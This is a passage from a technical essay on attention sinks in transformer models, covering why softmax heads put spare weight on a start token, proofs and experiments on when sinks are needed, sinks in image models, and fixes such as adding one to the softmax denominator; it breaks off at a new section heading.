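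As in the formula that Cai and colleagues derived, training raises the scores of tokens whose values do better than the head's current average and lowers the others. Here the values change too. A token's value improves at a rate proportional to the token's weight, because a token with more weight has more effect on the output. A small lead therefore grows, since the leading token gets more weight and its value then improves faster.

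Varre and colleagues prove that, if all the weights start out equal, the token whose value happened to be best at the start ends up with all the weight in the limit, even though an even blend could do the task just as well. The guaranteed rate of convergence is very slow. When the head is instead trained to match a target vector exactly, the weights become only partly concentrated. Varre and colleagues didn't see the same effect in simulations with sigmoid weights, where a token's value doesn't have to be better than an average for its weight to grow.

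If every position in a text needs roughly the same output from a head, this process moves all their weight to the same token, which becomes a sink. Real heads are more constrained than the simplified head because their scores come from shared query and key matrices. Varre and colleagues still found the predicted difference in Apple's 7-billion-parameter models, where the softmax model's heads put a larger share of their weight on the top-scoring token than the sigmoid model's heads did.

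This supports the selection view better than anything in the formula for a single pass, because the division makes a head concentrate on one token over the course of training. However, that token may be little better than the others. Varre and colleagues also trained a classifier on texts in which every token revealed the correct label. A model with one softmax head came to rely on so few tokens that changing one could easily reverse its answer. The effect faded with more heads and layers, which concentrated on different tokens. Selecting one of many equally good tokens because of a chance advantage at the start of training is hardly a decision.

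### Predicting as well without competition

Gu and colleagues' loss figures and Ramapuram and colleagues' benchmarks both indicate that a language model doesn't need forced competition to predict well. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* adds a task on which softmax attention must form a sink, while ReLU attention, which doesn't normalise its weights, doesn't need one. The arithmetic view predicted both that the sinks would disappear and that performance would be similar.

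But the selection view predicted only that models without the division would be worse at finding one relevant item among many. Average loss is a poor test of that, because most words are predictable from nearby text and few depend on a single distant token. The nine benchmarks consist mainly of short questions and passages, so they don't test it well either.

Work on Softpick, which relaxes the sum-to-one requirement, shows how good average performance can hide a failure of this kind. Softpick subtracts 1 from the exponential of each score, sets negative results to zero, and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the results before any were set to zero. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.788, 0.212 and 0. If every score is negative, every weight is zero. *Underscoring the Problem* (Sood, Singh and Bansal, 2026) reports that Softpick removes sinks in small models at a similar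 training loss, but that its advantages fade as models grow. The paper's 130-million-parameter Softpick model almost always retrieved a number hidden in about 1,024 tokens of text, but its 230-million-parameter model never did.

Another of their results is evidence against blaming the missing competition. They trained a second model with the same rule for computing weights and changed only how the training signal passes through the denominator. At 230 million parameters, this model retrieved the number every time at about 1,024 tokens and 77.6% of the time at about 2,048. So weights that needn't add up to one can support retrieval, though they may be harder to train. Each result comes from a single training run, and Sood and colleagues caution that chance could account for the difference.

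Selection also doesn't have to involve competition. A university can admit its best hundred applicants or everyone who scores above 80%, and it turns people away in both cases. A softmax head resembles the first policy, since its weights have a fixed total however poorly the tokens match. A sigmoid head resembles the second. It can nearly exclude every token that matches poorly by giving it a weight close to zero, even if that means all of them. By the definition of selection used here, the sigmoid head may even have the stronger claim to be selecting. The trained models count against the idea that heads select because their weights must add up to one.

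## A head in Gemma 7B that usually does nothing, and a proof that sinks can be necessary

A softmax head can also, in effect, select none of the tokens if it has a sink to take the weight. One head in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, does this at most positions in a text. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found it while studying how the model keeps track of word order, in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* The head attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS, the sink. Gemma splits "I'm" into "I", an apostrophe and "m", so at "m" the head attends to the apostrophe, and at the other two tokens it attends to BOS.

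Barbero and several co-authors returned to this head in 2025 and found that BOS had the smallest value norm of all the tokens, so attending to it adds very little to the residual stream. They compared the head to an if-else statement that uses the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise does nothing.

### How softmax can act as a switch

Suppose BOS always scores 8, an apostrophe in the previous position scores 12, and every other token scores 0. These scores are made up. With 20 visible tokens besides BOS, the weights are:

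| Token | Weight without an apostrophe | Weight with an apostrophe |
|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.993 | 0.018 |
| Apostrophe | – | 0.982 |
| All others together | 0.007 | 0.0001 |

The score of BOS works as a threshold. An apostrophe with a score of 8 would get the same weight as BOS, and one with a score of 4 would get only about 0.018. If we ignore the other tokens, an apostrophe with score s gets a weight of 1/(1 + exp(8 − s)), which is the sigmoid function shifted by 8. So a softmax head behaves almost like a sigmoid head when nearly all its weight goes to the sink and one other token.

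This works only if BOS gets about the same score at every position, and there is some evidence that sinks do. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) tried 128 random tokens as the last token of a short text in OLMo 7B, an open model. In the layer they examined, the scores of the sink tokens varied far less than those of other tokens.

The head also has to tell the previous token from all the earlier ones. Gemma splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. The fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. If the fastest pair in the query lines up with that of a key one place back, its contribution to the score drops to 54% for a key two places back and becomes negative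 at three. The slowest pair's contribution hardly changes over 1,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues found that the apostrophe head uses fast pairs to detect an apostrophe in the previous position, and they believe it uses a band of slow pairs to find BOS from any distance.

Even slowly rotating pairs turn a long way in a long enough text. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating pair can't keep nearly all its weight on a chosen token in an arbitrarily long text, because a token at some other distance will score too high. Real heads have many pairs, so the proof doesn't cover them directly, but it suggests that a default that relies on finding BOS could fail in very long texts.

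### Heads that work on code and rest on prose

Guo and colleagues describe a head in Llama 2 7B that responds to the kind of text rather than to a single character. Its attention pattern varies with the content on code from GitHub, but on Wikipedia articles it puts its attention weight on the first token. They call a head active when it adds a lot to the residual stream and dormant when it adds very little.

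They tested this by setting the head's values to zero. Llama 2's predictions became much worse on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. This is better evidence of a no-op than attention patterns alone, because it measures how much the predictions depend on the head. The researchers chose this head because its condition is easy to interpret. They report that many other heads switch between the two states, though often under less obvious conditions.

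They then reproduced the behaviour in a one-layer transformer with one head and a feed-forward layer. The training sequences start with BOS and continue with characters that follow the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare. Three characters (t, e and the space) are triggers, and the character after a trigger copies the one before the trigger. The trained head attends to the preceding character at triggers and to BOS elsewhere. Without the head, the model could no longer copy but predicted ordinary characters as well as before, because the feed-forward layer handles those.

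The model had nearly mastered the task after 1,000 training steps, but the sink kept growing as the score of BOS rose and its value shrank. Guo and colleagues explain this as mutual reinforcement. Training shifts weight to BOS when its value is small, because the other tokens only add errors, and shrinks that value when the weight is large, because the value then affects the output more. In their simplified model, the score of BOS grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time. The total weight on sinks in one layer of OLMo 7B likewise rose above 0.9 early in training and stayed there, while the sinks' values shrank.

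Their analysis allows a solution without a sink, in which the value of BOS exactly cancels what the other tokens contribute. This solution relies on the assumption that every text contains the same number of each character. If the earlier characters vary, a fixed value for BOS can't cancel all their contributions.

### A sink is not proof that a head is idle

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested how many heads 14 models could do without. For each input, they picked out heads that looked inactive by one of 12 measures and set their outputs to zero. On average, they could remove just over 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. Gu and colleagues found sinks in 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B, so having a sink doesn't seem to be enough to make a head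 removable.

For most models, the best way to tell whether a head was inactive was to compare the length of its output with that of the other heads in its layer. Using attention weight on the first token instead would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads, on average. A head can be inactive without concentrating its attention on one token, for instance by spreading it over several tokens with short value vectors.

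The experiment removes a head for the whole input, so the gap between 99% and 12% doesn't show that most sinks have some other purpose. The apostrophe head does nothing at most positions, but removing it would do damage wherever an apostrophe matters.

### A task that forces a sink

The experiments so far show that heads use sinks to do nothing, but they leave open whether training could have found another way. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Yuval Ran-Milo proves that one simple task requires a sink.

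Each sequence begins with BOS, and exactly one later token is a trigger. Three entries in each token's vector mark it as BOS, a trigger or an ordinary token. The other entries, at least two, are random, except in BOS, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. For the sequence BOS, z, trigger t, w, the correct outputs are zero, zero, (z + t)/2 and zero.

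The first theorem concerns a single softmax head with no feed-forward layer. If the head's largest error on any input is small enough, then on nearly all inputs the head must put nearly all its weight on BOS at every ordinary position. However strictly "nearly all" is defined, some level of error is small enough for this to hold.

The reason is that a token has only one value vector in a head, whichever position attends to it. The output at the trigger depends on the content of the ordinary tokens, so their values must carry that content. At an ordinary position, where the output must be zero, those same values would make it nonzero. The head can't change the values for that position, so it has to change the weights, and softmax can't make them all zero.

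The proof makes this precise by assuming there is no sink and deriving a contradiction. Let η be the head's largest error, and let a token's value include the effect of the output matrix.

1. BOS can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, and the output there must be zero. The length of its value is therefore at most η.

2. Now put an ordinary token z directly after BOS. The output must again be within η of zero, and BOS contributes at most η, so the weight on z times the length of its value is at most 2η.

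3. Adding tokens to a softmax can only lower the weights of those already there, so the same limit holds in longer sequences. A similar argument with three tokens shows that when one ordinary token attends to another, the weight times the length of the value is at most 4η.

4. If there is no sink, then on a substantial share of inputs some ordinary token gets at least a fixed weight γ. By the limits above, the length of its value is at most 4η/γ. As the error shrinks, the value matrix has to crush all such tokens to almost nothing.

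5. Because the content varies continuously, the crushed tokens must include two, z and z′, that differ clearly in one content entry and in nothing else. Put each of them between BOS and the same trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between z and z′, but BOS and the crushed token contribute almost nothing there. Only the trigger's own value is left, and a change in its weight can move the output along only one direction. With at least two content entries to choose from, one can always pick an entry for which the required difference points mostly in another direction. The head must therefore make a large error on at least one of the two sequences.

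Suppose the error is 0.001 and the weight on ordinary tokens is 0.2. The crushed values are then at most 0.02 long. If z and z′ differ by 1, the correct outputs differ by at least 0.35 outside the trigger's direction, but the head's outputs can differ there by at most 0.042.

The third step rules out the kind of cancellation that Guo and colleagues' analysis allowed. Ordinary tokens can't offset each other in a long sequence, because each must already be harmless in a short one.

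Positions after the trigger need an extra argument to rule out the head putting its spare weight on the trigger instead of BOS. When the trigger directly follows BOS, the correct output is the trigger token itself, which includes a marker entry of 1, so the trigger's value vector can't be much shorter than 1. Putting the spare weight on the trigger at later positions would add far too much to the output.

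### Several layers, and a head without the constraint

The theorem for several layers is weaker. If the trigger isn't directly after BOS, at least one layer must have a strong sink at some ordinary position, on nearly all inputs. The theorem doesn't identify the layer or the position.

Its proof covers stacks of attention layers with nothing else between them. Such a stack outputs a weighted average of the original tokens, after multiplying them by all the value matrices in turn. The second token's weight on itself in that average is the product of its weights on itself in each layer. If no layer has a sink, each of those weights is at least some fixed positive amount, so the product can't be zero. The rest of the argument is the same as for one layer.

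The product shrinks quickly, though. If the second token keeps a weight of at least 0.1 on itself in each of four layers, the guaranteed share is only 0.0001, and the proof produces a contradiction only for models with an error below about 0.00001.

Without normalisation, the same task has an exact solution with no sink. Ran-Milo uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides positive ones by the number of tokens after BOS. The trigger gives a score of 1 to itself and every ordinary token, and 0 to BOS. In the sequence BOS, z, t, the weights at the trigger are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which produce the correct average. An ordinary token gives every token a score of 0, so its weights and output are all zero. The division doesn't make tokens compete, because the divisor depends only on position, so one token's score can't lower another's weight.

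Ran-Milo then trained models on sequences of 16 tokens. In 1,000 test sequences where the trigger was the eighth token, a single softmax head put almost all its weight on BOS at every ordinary position, with hardly any variation. A ReLU head solved the task about as well with almost no weight on BOS. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads each, every head had a sink. In one with four layers of four heads each, every layer had at least one sink, but one head in the last layer put almost no weight on BOS. ReLU models of both sizes had no sinks.

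These experiments matter because the theorem guarantees a sink only when the error is very small. To guarantee a weight of at least 0.9 on BOS with a single head and 16 tokens, the proof requires an error below about 0.00002, even on generous assumptions. Training stopped once the errors were below 0.01, so the proof does not guarantee the sinks that appeared in the trained models. Those sinks suggest that the pressure towards a sink starts well before a model is nearly perfect.

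### How far the theorem reaches

The first theorem applies to softmax and to any other attention rule under which the weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never raises an existing weight. Sparsemax and entmax meet both conditions, so the need for a sink remains even though they can give individual tokens a weight of exactly zero. The theorem doesn't cover sigmoid attention, because its weights can all be close to zero.

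The proof covers only averaging, though Ran-Milo expects it to extend with few changes to a head that retrieves one particular earlier token when triggered, which is closer to what the apostrophe head does. It does not show that most heads in a language model perform tasks of this kind.

A more serious limitation is that the theorems leave out feed-forward layers. In a full transformer, the feed-forward layer after a head receives both the head's output and the current token's own vector. It could in principle recognise an ordinary token and subtract what the head added, so that the whole layer outputs zero without a sink. The theorems therefore prove that the head needs a sink if it has to produce the zero itself, but in a real model a later component could cancel the head's output, or a gate could scale it to zero. Standard models apparently learn the sink instead, perhaps because it is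 easier to learn than an exact subtraction.

If sinks serve a purpose, we might expect training to produce them in whatever way a model's design allows. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting parts: a learned constant in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's treatment of the position vector, and the structure of the key matrix. Models that lacked any one of these parts still developed sinks. This fits the idea that sinks are useful, and it also means that a model trained without one of these causes may still develop a sink in another way.

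### Keeping tokens from blending together

A second explanation of sinks concerns the whole network rather than the task of a single head. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) treats a transformer as a network through which tokens pass information to each other. Each round of averaging makes the tokens' vectors more alike, and after enough layers the model might no longer tell the tokens apart. Barbero and co-authors argued in 2025 that sinks protect against this over-mixing.

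The argument starts from a limit on how much a change in one token's starting vector can alter another token's final vector. To compute this limit, one multiplies the attention weights along each route through the layers from the changed token to the other, then adds up the results for all routes. A constant for each layer accounts for the other operations, and staying in place through the residual stream also counts as a step. If a route passes through two heads with weights of 0.2 each, the product is 0.04. If sinks take 90% of the weight in both heads and the other weights shrink in proportion, the product falls to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. The reduction is larger over more layers.

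BOS suits this role because the causal mask keeps it from receiving information from any other token. Attention to BOS therefore carries no information from one word to another.

This argument depends on the residual stream. Lee cites a proof that in a network made only of attention, all tokens converge to the same vector if every token can attend, directly or indirectly, to one common token. BOS is such a token. If a head's output replaced a token's vector, a strong sink would make every token look like BOS after one layer. Sinks can keep tokens distinct only because the head adds its output to the existing vector and because BOS has a short value vector.

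To test the idea, Barbero and co-authors changed one word in a prompt and measured how far the effect spread to other tokens' vectors. In Gemma 7B, it spread much less when the prompt began with BOS than when they left BOS out, as the limit predicts. But Gemma was trained with BOS in place, and the Llama 2 experiments with a sliding cache showed that removing a sink greatly increases the other attention weights. Some of the extra spreading may therefore come from running the model in a state that never occurred in training.

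They also found sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family. This percentage depends on how much weight a token must get to count as a sink, so it doesn't contradict the 99% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Su and colleagues cite 98% for Llama and similar models, but that figure includes every head in which the first token gets more weight than any other. One would expect so much idle weight in a very large model if deeper networks need more protection from mixing, but also if larger models have more specialised heads, each of which is relevant less often.

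### Whether the two explanations compete

The two explanations are mostly compatible. A head that does nothing also mixes nothing, so a sink would limit mixing by letting the head do nothing. The first explanation describes what a head does at a given position, and the second suggests why a network benefits when many heads do it.

The two explanations could still make different predictions about a head that has something useful to add. If sinks exist only for heads with nothing to contribute, such a head should become active. If sinks also limit mixing, it might stay inactive because its contribution would blur the tokens more than it would help. The apostrophe head and the code head fit the first prediction, since a relevant token or kind of text activates them.

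No-ops also make it easier to explain why the first token got far less attention when only the final answer counted in training than when every position did. The danger of mixing might seem the same in both cases, though a defender of the second explanation could reply that keeping all the tokens distinct matters less when the model has only one answer to give. Lee presents both explanations and regards the question as unsettled, which seems right.

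Both explanations require a head to have little influence at many positions. A head without normalisation can do that by making all its weights small, so neither explanation makes the sink itself valuable.

### Switches and thermostats

At "m" in "I'm", the apostrophe head's output comes almost entirely from one token, which meets the definition of selection. Where there is no apostrophe to respond to, the head adds almost nothing. In practice, then, it can also select none of the tokens, which softmax seemed to rule out.

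But a thermostat also responds to a condition. It turns on the heating when the temperature falls below a set level, much as the head responds when a token's score rises above that of BOS. The thermostat is in one way more sophisticated, because the heating changes the temperature it measures next, while the head's output can't affect its own scores in the same pass.

The head does more than a thermostat in another way, because its output depends on the input, while a thermostat sends the same signal whenever it is on. The head in Guo and colleagues' small model copies whichever character came before the trigger, and the one in the trigger task produces a different average for every sequence. This makes the head a better example of selection than the thermostat, since it determines which information gets through as well as whether any does.

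This doesn't bring the head much closer to making a decision, which requires rating the options against some goal. The apostrophe head's scores reflect whether the previous token is an apostrophe. The head doesn't compute whether using that apostrophe or doing nothing would lead to a better next prediction. Training made that comparison over many texts and set the threshold accordingly, and the head now applies the threshold without repeating the comparison.

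The switching does not depend on normalisation either. Ran-Milo's ReLU head turns on at the trigger and off elsewhere, just as the softmax head does. While off, the softmax head has to keep its weight on BOS, whereas the ReLU head assigns no weight.

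## Attention sinks in image models: one pattern, two computations

Gemma's apostrophe head suggests that a head attending to a sink has nothing to add, but this interpretation works only if the sink's value vector is short. In image models, it often isn't. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found sinks with short value vectors and sinks with ordinary ones in the same model, then altered the vectors to see what each kind of sink does.

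The models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Most add a classification token, whose final vector summarises the image. The models use no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other, and a sink can hold information about the whole image.

### Background patches with very long vectors

An earlier finding gave some reason to think sinks in image models do hold such information. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, an image model from Meta. About 2% of its patches ended up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches were mostly in plain background areas, where a patch looks like its neighbours, so its own content is redundant.

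To find out what these vectors contained, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers on one patch vector at a time.

| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy from an ordinary patch | Accuracy from a long-vector patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |

They concluded that the model discards the local content of these patches and reuses them to store information about the whole image. To fix this, they added registers, extra learned tokens that start out the same for every image and that the model discards at the end. In models trained with registers, the long patch vectors disappeared. On one benchmark, a method for locating objects with DINOv2's patch vectors also improved from 35.3 to 55.4.

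Sun and colleagues, who discovered massive activations, proposed instead that registers work as constants. They replaced every register's vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, which removed any information about the current image. The largest DINOv2 model still classified 87.0% of ImageNet images correctly, the same as before, and the accuracy of three smaller models changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. This suggests that registers do act as constants, at least for classification. The two results are compatible, because a linear classifier shows what a token's vector contains, not whether other tokens use it.

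### Two hypotheses and how to tell them apart

In Fesser and colleagues' first hypothesis, adaptive no-op, a sink with a near-zero value vector lets the head switch off for some tokens, as in Gemma's apostrophe head. In their second hypothesis, broadcast, the sink's value vector has ordinary length, so every token that attends to it receives much the same update. Both computations produce the same bright stripe in an attention map.

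The first diagnostic is the sink's value norm. Suppose the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the weight, no value vector is longer than V, and the head's output is no longer than δ. The other tokens together contribute at most εV, so the sink's own contribution can't be longer than δ + εV. Dividing by its weight gives

‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

where v is the sink's value vector. If the sink has 0.95 of the weight, V is 1 and the output is at most 0.02 long, the sink's value can't be longer than 0.074. A strong sink in an idle head must therefore have a short value. With only half the weight on the sink the limit is 1.04, which rules out nothing, because the other tokens could still cancel the sink's contribution.

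The second diagnostic is the rank of the update, treated as a table in which each row is the head's output for one token. If a sink with an ordinary value dominates, each row is roughly that value times a weight, so the rows are nearly parallel and the table has a rank of about one. Fesser and colleagues use stable rank, which is exactly 1 for parallel rows and 2 if the rows are spread equally over two perpendicular directions. This diagnostic is less independent than it sounds, since a rank near one follows whenever nearly all the weight is on an ordinary value.

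Broadcasting the same vector to every token leaves the differences between their vectors unchanged, so it doesn't make the tokens more alike. A broadcast sink is therefore compatible with the idea that sinks protect a network from over-mixing.

### Training each kind on purpose

The researchers designed a small task for each kind to check that training can produce both. In the no-op task, a single attention head receives 32 random tokens. It must output zero for tokens on one side of a fixed dividing line and reproduce the others. Training produced a sink with a near-zero value. Sinks formed fastest when about half the tokens needed a zero output, but they also formed when 10% or 90% did.

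In a variant of this task, the head had to leave some tokens unchanged and cancel the rest to zero. The tokens to be left unchanged gave 99.3% of their attention to a dedicated sink, compared with 1.2% for the others. The sink's value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. Setting this vector to zero left the error at 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary one raised the error to 0.500. The attention weights were the same in both tests, so the head's output for the unchanged tokens had stayed small only because the sink's value vector was short.

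The broadcast task requires a two-layer transformer to find the token that scores highest in a fixed direction, rotate its vector and add the result to every token. The chosen token became a sink with a value vector of ordinary length. When the researchers replaced its second-layer value with that of the chosen token from another sequence, the model's outputs moved close to the correct answers for that sequence, and the error against those answers fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Inserting the value of an unchosen token changed the outputs just as much, but not towards those answers. The sink in this task therefore passes information to the other tokens.

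### Both kinds in DINOv2

In DINOv2, the main sink is the classification token in early layers and patches in deeper layers. Sinks are also concentrated in particular heads. In the large version, some heads have a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never have one.

In the giant version, the sinks fell into two groups. Sinks in early-to-middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones, as the no-op hypothesis predicts. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a rank of about one, as the broadcast hypothesis predicts. The same two groups appeared in an image model from OpenAI.

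They then intervened on individual sinks and measured how much the patches' final vectors changed.

| Intervention | No-op sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the sink's value from another image | Little change | Much less change than with an ordinary value |
| Insert an ordinary token's value | Large change | Large change |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

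The Llama 2 results left open whether deleting a sink does damage by removing its value or by raising the other tokens' weights. The first and last rows help answer this for image models. Deleting a no-op sink does damage only by raising the other tokens' weights, while deleting a broadcast sink also does damage by removing its value.

The second row is surprising under the broadcast hypothesis, because another image's sink value did far less harm than an ordinary value, as did the head's average sink value. If these sinks carried a summary of the image, another image's value should have been badly wrong, as it was in the small task. Fesser and colleagues accept that these heads broadcast largely the same thing for every image, so the term "broadcast" overstates what is close to adding a constant. Registers behaved similarly when Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages.

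Some image models work about as well without their sinks. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Stable Diffusion 3, which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in many steps. At every step, they blocked attention to the most-attended token in each head of one or three layers. The images matched their prompts as well as before, though they changed about six times as much as when the researchers blocked random tokens. These sinks were relatively weak, receiving at most about 10% of the attention on average, so blocking them moved much less weight than blocking a typical language-model sink would.

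### Adding registers and gates

In a version of DINOv2 with four registers, the registers took over most of the attention that had gone to sinks among the patches and the classification token. Most of the new sinks had short values, and a smaller group had ordinary values and rank-one updates, so the registers moved both kinds of sink without removing either. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, a 2025 follow-up, imitates the effect of registers without retraining by editing the activity of the few neurons that create the long vectors.

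A gate gives a head another way to contribute nothing. It multiplies each entry of the head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. Fesser and colleagues trained four image models from scratch. Two had gates, and two had a separate route for shared information, which combines all the tokens into one vector and adds it to each token in a learned proportion. A penalty during training discouraged attention from adding the same thing to every token.

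| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Separate route and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gates, separate route and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

Gates eliminated the detected no-op sinks, as expected if those sinks served to silence heads. But broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common. Fesser and colleagues infer that making heads easy to silence moves shared computation into broadcast sinks, and that the separate route then takes over much of that computation. The model with the fewest sinks was also the least accurate, so removing sinks isn't a sensible goal in itself.

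The researchers counted a sink when at least 90% of the tokens gave at least half their attention to the same token. They checked 368 heads per image, so even 0.25 sinks per image is a tiny fraction of the heads. When they required all the tokens to do so, the standard model had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, which left almost nothing for gates to remove. Broadcast sinks still rose under the stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image. Each model comes from a single training run, and the two with the separate route also started from different settings.

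The count of broadcast sinks also ignores the gate, because it relies on attention weights and value norms, and the gate acts after both. A gated head could put all its weight on an ordinary value, close its gate and add nothing, yet still count as having a broadcast sink. Some of the 3.80 may therefore be idle heads that no longer need a short value to keep their output near zero.

### What an attention map leaves out

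An attention map can't show whether a head is reading information from a token or attending to it to avoid reading anything, since the weight can be 0.95 in both cases. Kobayashi and colleagues' value-weighted measure for BERT already helped distinguish these cases, and the interventions confirm that the difference is real, because zeroing the token's value matters only when the head is reading information from it.

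The sinks in DINOv2 add a third possibility. A head can add the same vector to every patch of every image, with the output determined by the token that gets the most weight. Such a head selects very little from the current image, because the image hardly affects the output, even though this looks like selection if the test is whether the winning token matters.

### Comparable evidence from language models

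Fesser and colleagues ran their tests on image models, and part of their method doesn't carry over to language models. A BOS token can attend only to itself, so its value in a given head is the same in every text. Anything it broadcasts must therefore be constant, and swapping its value for the one from another text would change nothing.

Sinks in language models do seem to broadcast a vector. Sun and colleagues found that the sinks in Llama-2-7B add nearly the same vector at every position and a very similar one in different texts. Sinks that keep a head quiet are therefore harder to distinguish from sinks that broadcast in language models than in image models, because a sink's value vector can be short enough to keep a head fairly quiet and still add a small constant.

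Experiments on whole heads also show how little can be inferred from attention weights. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that also handles video and audio. Two of the heads gave their sinks almost the same attention, 0.76 and 0.78. On one video hallucination test, removing the first improved accuracy by 0.88% and removing the second reduced it by 3.43%. The mismatch Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found between first-token attention and inactivity was especially wide in one OLMo 2 model, where only 1.5% of heads were identified as removable using first-token attention, compared with 19.5% using output length.

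Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, describe something closer to a real broadcast. In one head of Microsoft's language model Phi-3 Medium, two different tokens acted as sinks for different parts of a prompt. Each added its own "tag" to the tokens attending to it, and the two groups were still distinct many layers later. They suggest that first-token sinks switch heads off or supply constants, while sinks later in a text mark its segments. They also construct a two-layer model that uses such tags to average only the numbers after a separator. This shows that a model can use tags for this task, but not that it has to.

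Their evidence for tagging in Phi-3 comes mostly from how vectors cluster. A test like Fesser and colleagues' would swap the values of two such later sinks and check whether the tokens attending to them change groups, but none of these language-model studies does this.

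## Letting a head decline: extra terms in the denominator, learned sinks and gates

Most attention sinks emerge during training, as heads learn to put spare attention weight on a start marker or a patch of image background. Designers can instead build a sink into the head, or let the head scale down its own output so that it doesn't need one. Several large models released since 2025 use one of these two methods.

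### Adding one to the denominator

The simplest version comes from a blog post by a software developer. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, argued that softmax suits consumers choosing a car, but not attention heads, whose contribution to the residual stream ought to be optional. Miller compared a layer of such heads to a "deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed" and proposed adding one to the denominator:

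aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Suppose three tokens all score −5. Softmax gives each a weight of 1/3, as it would for any three equal scores. With 1 added to the denominator, each gets 0.0067/1.0202, or about 0.0066, and the three together get 0.02. The extra 1 matters less when the scores are higher. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.610, 0.225 and 0.083, compared with 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 under softmax. The ratios between the weights stay the same because they all have the same denominator.

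Since exp(0) is 1, this is ordinary softmax with one extra entry whose score and value vector are always zero. Economists do the same when they model shopping. A shopper who looks at three jackets can leave without buying any, so the model includes an outside option of buying nothing, usually with a score of zero. Without that option, the model would predict the same total sales for three unattractive jackets as for three attractive ones, because every shopper would have to buy something.

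The outside option makes the weights depend on the overall level of the scores. Lowering all three scores in the example by 7 leaves the softmax weights unchanged, but under Miller's rule it cuts the total weight from 0.917 to 0.010. Luce's axiom still holds if taking nothing counts as one of the options. Miller's rule is arguably a more realistic model of choice than softmax, since people can usually decline every option.

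### Testing the extra one in GPT-2

Miller's post contained no experiments. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters, identical except that one had the extra 1 in the softmax denominator. In the standard model, the first token received 46% of all attention and was the most-attended token for 53% of head-position pairs. With the extra 1, these figures fell to 4% and 2%. Training was just as stable, and the model performed as well.

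They also tested Xiao and colleagues' idea that the sink forms on the first token because every later token can see it. They trained a model with ordinary softmax but no mask among the first ten tokens, adjusting the training objective to suit. A sink still formed, but on the fifth token. The mask therefore influences where the sink forms, while softmax creates the need for one. Nothing about the mask favours the fifth token over the other nine, so the sink's position may be an accident of training.

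Miller proposed adding one to the softmax denominator mainly to make models easier to compress. Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits works badly when a few of them are enormous, and Miller was almost certain that the change would remove these outliers. Kaul and colleagues found that certain entries in every token's vector stayed very large even with the change, and traced this to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Combining the change with a modified version of Adam solved the problem. Compressing the weights to 4 bits then raised perplexity by 0.3, compared with an increase of 3,565 for a standard model.

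This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that massive activations disappeared when heads had an extra key to attend to. The two results are compatible if massive activations on the sink token and large entries at every position have different causes. Kaul and colleagues accept that sinks could explain the most extreme values, which occur on the first token.

MIT HAN Lab, which discovered how much Llama 2 depends on its first tokens, reports a less favourable result in *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*. A model trained with the extra 1 in the denominator still needed several first tokens in its cache, while the model with a dedicated sink token did not. Average attention to the first token can be low even if a few heads still rely on it, which may explain the difference. Fixing the extra score at zero is also inconvenient, because a head can then decline only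 by pushing every real score well below zero.

### A learned sink is a gate

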